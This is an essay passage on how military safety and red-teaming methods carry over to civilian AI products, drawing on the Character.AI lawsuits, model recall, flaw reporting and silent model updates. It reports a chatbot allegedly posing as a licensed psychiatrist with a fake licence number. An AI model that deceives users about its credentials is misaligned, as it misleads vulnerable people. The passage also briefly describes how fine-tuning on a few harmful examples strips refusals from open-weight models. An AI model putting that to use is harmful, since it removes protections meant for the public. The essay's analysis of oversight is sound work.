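Character.AI is an app for chatting with computer characters that imitate celebrities, historical figures or fictional people. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to the lawsuit, he felt he had fallen in love with one of the characters, and the company neither notified a parent nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Other families also sued. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that in early 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had a licensing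 deal with it, agreed to settle several of the lawsuits, so those cases did not establish whether the chats caused the deaths.

In the lawsuit's account, the boy was a customer who used the app for the purpose the company advertised, and nobody attacked it. A red cell would therefore have had no enemy to imitate.

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. Its statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Leading AI company to ban kids from chatbots*, mentioned questions about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The company did not concede that open-ended chat harms them. If it does, checking messages against a list of forbidden outputs won't reveal the problem, because months of conversation could cause harm even if every message passes the filter.

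Short tests would probably miss it as well. In a court filing summarised in Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), a group of US states put average use at about 120 minutes a day, so an hour-long test covers half of an average day's use. STPA would do somewhat better, because analysts using it look for commands that continue too long, which should lead them to a character that stays in role after a user has mentioned suicide.

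The assumption that there is an opponent is fairly easy to drop, because red teaming in the UK Ministry of Defence's sense never needed one. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to ask whether a system could work against people's interests, and what the organisation did or failed to do that could cause it to fail in real use. For a companion app, the team might include a child psychologist and someone who answers complaints from parents.

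CSET suggests releasing a product to a small group first. That is fine for an app that pays bills of up to $20, but no company should recruit distressed 14-year-olds to find out whether a chatbot makes them worse. The chatbot's developer would have to rely on clinicians, complaints and trials with adults, which are all imperfect guides to how a lonely teenager will react.

### Who can stop the product

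A commander can order a unit to stop using a faulty weapon, but an AI developer may be unable to stop the use of a faulty model, even one that runs only on large companies' servers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven that host models from several developers. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. The developer Cohere retired a model in September 2025, but Amazon served it until August 2026.

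These delays may have been harmless, since customers need time to switch, but they matter if a developer withdraws a model because it is dangerous. The bill-paying firm should find out which company runs the model it rents, and whether a shutdown by the developer would include that copy. Otherwise the duty manager may follow the firm's emergency plan and contact somebody who can't help.

Authority over a product can also pass from one company to another. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that a new company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app, and that the sale needs a judge's approval. The Delaware court scheduled its hearing for 7 and 8 December. The states that object to the sale say the contract does not require the buyer to follow the app's existing privacy policies after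 the sale or to honor users' requests to delete their data. An executive who accepted a risk for the old company will have no say in how the new one manages it.

### Open weights and recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can shut down every copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. The company could roll back the GPT-4o update that flattered users, but it could not roll back gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), websites that host such a model can remove it, which hinders many casual wrongdoers, but existing copies remain. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

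*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies which procedures in an existing risk-management set rely on the developer's control. Many depend on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or reverse a release. Tse and Galeev work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and wrote the framework with staff of Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models. The 12-hour rollback that Z.ai reported to the Future of Life Institute can reach only people who use its models on servers it controls.

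Safeguards don't survive well in downloaded copies either. A user can switch off a separate filter. Refusals that the developer trained into the model are harder to remove, but Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo them, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write the examples. Most users couldn't do this, but once one skilled team has removed the safeguards and published the result, anybody can download it. A red team that tests only what an ordinary user could do to the original model therefore misses the modified copies that the same user could download.

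Developers can act more effectively before release. They can, for example, filter dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned. Several studies found that filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, although Casper and colleagues cite another in which it had little effect on gpt-oss. It is also unclear how to remove knowledge of attacking computers without removing knowledge of defending them. And a model that never learned a dangerous fact may still be able to use it if a search tool supplies it.

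Staged release deals with the recall problem more directly. Z.ai first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then opened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until that last step, the company could still withdraw the model. In military terms, publishing the weights is a decision point with an absolute deadline, and the developer needs the relevant information before then. Tse and colleagues also recommend a lower threshold for dangerous ability in open models than in closed ones, which makes sense when mistakes can't be corrected.

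Once a dangerous model is in circulation, governments can only protect its likely targets. In the exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe, officials' suggestions included simulated attacks on critical systems. Such preparations take months, so starting them on the day of the release is too late.

### Users without training or orders

An army chooses who operates a weapon, trains them and punishes them for ignoring procedures, whereas an app's maker may not even know a user's age. Before Character.AI banned open-ended chat for teenagers, Hwb, the Welsh Government's education website, warned that the app's users typed in their own date of birth and could easily lie. According to the states' filing, more than 2.1 million of the app's 21 million US accounts had a declared age under 18, but this excludes an unknown number of children who claimed to be adults.

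Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI's ban would take full effect by 25 November that year. The ban resembles the US military's first choice of safeguard because it removes the suspected hazard instead of warning about it. But it protects only children the company can identify. Character.AI said it would estimate users' ages with both its own software and outside tools.

A rough calculation with three invented rates shows how hard this is. Suppose one in 20 of the 18.9 million accounts with a declared adult age belongs to a child, and the check recognises 90 percent of those children but wrongly flags 5 percent of adults. The check would find about 850,000 children and miss about 95,000. It would also flag nearly 900,000 adults, more than the children it found. If flagged adults have to prove their age with an identity document, some will leave and others will hand over sensitive data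 to a company that may soon have a new owner.

Users also can't rely on what the product tells them about itself. A soldier who doubts an instruction can ask a superior, but a customer at home who doubts a chatbot might well ask the chatbot itself. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that one of its chatbots claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number.

Even the armed forces put limited trust in training. *MIL-STD-882C*, an older edition of the US military's safety standard, already listed it as the last resort. Methods that favour safer designs therefore transfer to civilian products better than methods that depend on a careful operator.

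### Losses and missions

A commander may accept casualties because the mission matters more. That judgement can be terrible or wrong, but the commander and the soldiers at least belong to the same organisation and have the same objective. A company that sells a companion app has no comparable claim on its customers. Its benefit is largely revenue, and a family that loses a child does not share that goal. Users also benefit, and many presumably enjoy the app without harm, but one user's benefit doesn't compensate another user for being harmed.

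Khlaaf and Myers West report Chauncey Starr's view that autocratic governments and military organisations give too much weight to the total loss to society because they want to preserve the regime. He thought democracies also consider how heavily a risk falls on each person. A risk matrix borrowed from the military can therefore rate a harm concentrated on vulnerable teenagers the same as one spread evenly over adults.

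Instead of citing a mission, companies may argue that their product makes fewer mistakes than a person. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety limit because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. Suppose customers of the bill-paying assistant pay one bill in 50 late when they do it themselves, and the assistant gets one in 1,000 wrong. The assistant is better on average, but customers forget their bills on different days, while one bad update could make the same mistake for thousands of them overnight, leaving the firm no time to phone their landlords. The comparison helps in deciding whether the assistant is worth having, but not in deciding how large a single failure the firm may risk.

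When a developer releases a model's weights openly, the people who benefit and the people who bear the risk may live on different continents. Tse and colleagues list benefits including independent research, models for neglected languages and tools for defenders. They propose judging the danger partly by how resilient the receiving society is, for example in its computer security or its checks on orders for synthetic DNA. But open weights become available to every society at once. A developer that judges the risk by conditions in a well-defended country is also deciding for the others, so its limit on acceptable risk should reflect the places least able to cope.

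### Secrecy and disclosure

Militaries often keep reports from red teams and wargames secret because an enemy could use them. Part of Van Riper's criticism of the Millennium Challenge wargame did not become public for more than a decade. Product safety depends much more on outsiders learning about faults, because a competitor's product may contain the same part and customers need to know when to stop using a product.

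Computer security inherited red teaming from the military but handles disclosure differently. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes the finding. CSET calls public disclosure essential to software security and suggests that AI developers could learn from it.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations, but only three accept anonymous reports. The forms vary widely in length, with 53 fields in one and seven in another. Organisations that receive reports seldom pass them on, so a researcher who finds a prompt that defeats several companies' models has to notify each company separately. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know that some of the channels existed.

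The reporting forms also reflect the assumption of an opponent. Three of the four that AI developers run accept only vulnerabilities, the security profession's term for conditions an attacker could exploit. The fourth, at OpenAI, takes reports of safety incidents. A parent whose child has become dependent on a chatbot has found a serious problem, but it doesn't fit a form designed for hackers to report vulnerabilities.

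Longpre and colleagues built a single form that covers every kind of flaw and can send one report to several developers and public databases. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The form should save people who report flaws a lot of work. It can't make a developer read a report or fix the flaw, and Longpre and colleagues have yet to show that it leads developers to fix flaws sooner.

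Outside testers face legal obstacles too. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine model providers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, or ban competing uses broadly enough to cover it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour that would legally protect people who test models in good faith, provided they meet conditions such as explaining their methods and notifying the provider. Seven of the nine providers publish numerical safety results themselves, but these scores do little to help another company check its own model unless the attacks used to produce them are published too.

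Full openness would be a mistake in some cases. If a researcher publishes an attack on an open-weight model, a repair deadline will not protect people who never install updates, so the attack may work for years. The evidence can also be private. In some Character.AI chats, users disclosed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Investigators may need some of those chats to understand what went wrong, but the users have good reason not to want them published.

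### Products that keep changing

Tests and safety cases describe a particular version of a system, but an AI provider can replace that version without changing the system's name. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, changed the model it offered as "deepseek-chat" across ten documented releases in 19 months. A customer who tested it in the first month and relied on the result in the last was using a different model from the one tested.

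Six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied document substantial retesting for major releases. The providers disclose far less about smaller changes, such as a new filter or new standing instructions to the model. Only two flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes, and none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one in the published evaluation. One person scored the providers, and a colleague checked the evidence. The scores are based on public documents, so they measure what companies disclose and may understate how much those companies test.

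*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small test in which Claude Sonnet 4 produced database code that passed every check one day and code that failed a check for safe encoding the next. A customer couldn't tell from that single failure whether the provider had changed something overnight, because models often give different answers to the same request.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by measuring how much an unchanged model varies between runs, and by stating how large a change a test could have missed. The bill-paying firm can do a simple version. Its repaired mail filter missed 17 of 400 forgeries, or 4.25 percent. If the firm tests an unchanged filter on two fresh sets of 400, the two counts will differ by no more than about

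$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2 \times 400 \times 0.0425 \times 0.9575} \approx 11$$

in 95 percent of cases. A rise from 17 misses to 27 could therefore be chance. If the firm reacts only to differences above 11 and an update doubles the true miss rate, it will overlook the change about one time in five. Larger tests would help, as would separate scores for different kinds of forgery, because a single total can hide a sharp decline in one of them.

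Nobody can repeat every test after every change, so Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A large shift in a model's abilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers would require new documentation. A change to a component around the model, such as a filter or a search tool, would require the provider to disclose it within a fixed time. The third trigger is the most useful to the bill-paying firm because it needs no judgement about how much behaviour has changed. The other two need thresholds, and Abraham and Bucknall give only examples of these. A provider could also tune its model to do well on the standard tests while its behaviour changes elsewhere.

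Open-weight models have an advantage here because a downloaded model stays the same until its user alters it. A firm that runs its own copy knows that last year's test was of the same model, but it doesn't get the developer's automatic fixes. That may be a good trade for a narrow task such as reading bills.

When a military exercise or campaign ends, the commander can collect the weapons and review the results, but a civilian AI product can be sold and keep running. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy, and its app will continue under another owner if the court agrees. A plan for retiring a product therefore has to cover a sale as well as a shutdown, including what happens to the safety records and the staff who understand them.

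### Military work outside combat

The six assumptions simplify military life. Armed forces spend most of their time at peace, when vehicles, fuel and tired people cause accidents with no enemy involved. They also expect their knowledge of a weapon to change. According to a passage of MIL-STD-882E quoted by AcqNotes, accident reports and user feedback may show that a risk is higher than previously thought after a system enters service, and an official must then accept the revised risk. An AI company could adopt that rule unchanged.

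Military coalitions manage without a single commander who can order everyone to do everything. A government that lends troops to a NATO operation keeps ultimate authority over them and may forbid certain tasks. Staff officers learn these restrictions before the operation and plan around them. The bill-paying firm and its model developer resemble a coalition more than a brigade. They could write a similar list of who will do what in an emergency, so that the firm would at least know which requests the developer is free to refuse.

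Soldiers also work among civilians who have no training and owe them no obedience. At a checkpoint, a driver who misunderstands a signal to stop may die. The soldiers can't train every driver, so they need barriers that slow cars and signals that a frightened stranger will understand. A designer of confirmation screens also has to slow untrained people down and give them signals they will understand, though the stakes are lower.

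Military methods do not always work well even in the military. Zimmerman, a US Army major, argues that units seldom consider risks to the force or the mission properly when they plan, and that the Army's risk process "is not working effectively". This is one officer's opinion, but it is a reason not to assume that a company will get good results just by copying the procedure.

### What changed when the methods moved to airliners

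Fault trees are one military method that transferred successfully to civil aviation. Boeing had used them on the Minuteman missile and began applying them to airliners in the 1960s. In 1970 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote failure probabilities into its rules for aircraft systems, which encouraged the rest of the industry to use fault trees. The diagrams could stay much the same, but different people had to accept the risk, investigate accidents and hear about faults.

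An official in the defence department accepts the residual risk of a missile. An airliner's manufacturer has to convince a regulator that the design meets public rules, and needs approval for later design changes. If a dangerous fault appears in service, the regulator can order every operator in its jurisdiction to repair the aircraft or stop flying it. The order can specify which aircraft it covers because each one has a serial number and maintenance records.

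Accident investigation became more independent of the people under scrutiny. The US government had investigated civil air accidents since the 1920s, long before fault trees existed. In 1967 Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board, but placed it in the same department as the FAA, whose decisions might have contributed to a crash. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975. The board can't write rules, but it publishes its findings, and the regulator has to respond to them publicly.

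Compulsory accident reports weren't enough, because they arrive after people have died. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about the approach. United warned its own pilots, but the TWA crew never got the warning. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential near-miss reporting system, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the FAA, which could take away their licences.

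After a serious crash, the US Air Force can hold both a confidential safety investigation, in which witnesses can speak freely, and a separate inquiry whose report it can release. An AI company could likewise keep an engineer's frank account of a bad decision confidential and still publish the facts of the incident.

The AI industry has adopted safety engineering's analytical methods faster than its institutions. Its reporting channels resemble those of the airlines before 1976, when a company could learn of a danger and warn only its own staff. The new incident laws mostly cover far larger harms than a misdirected payment or one user's death. No regulator can order the repair of a model that someone runs on their own computer. Even for hosted models, most providers don't give each version an identifier comparable to an aircraft's serial number. This is technically possible, since the hosting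 company Replicate already gives each version a code calculated from its contents, which lets a customer check that nothing has changed.

Chatbot harm is also harder to see than a plane crash. An investigator looking into a death would need the conversation, the exact version of the model and the instructions the company had given it. A law that created such investigators would have to require companies to keep all three, including through a bankruptcy sale.
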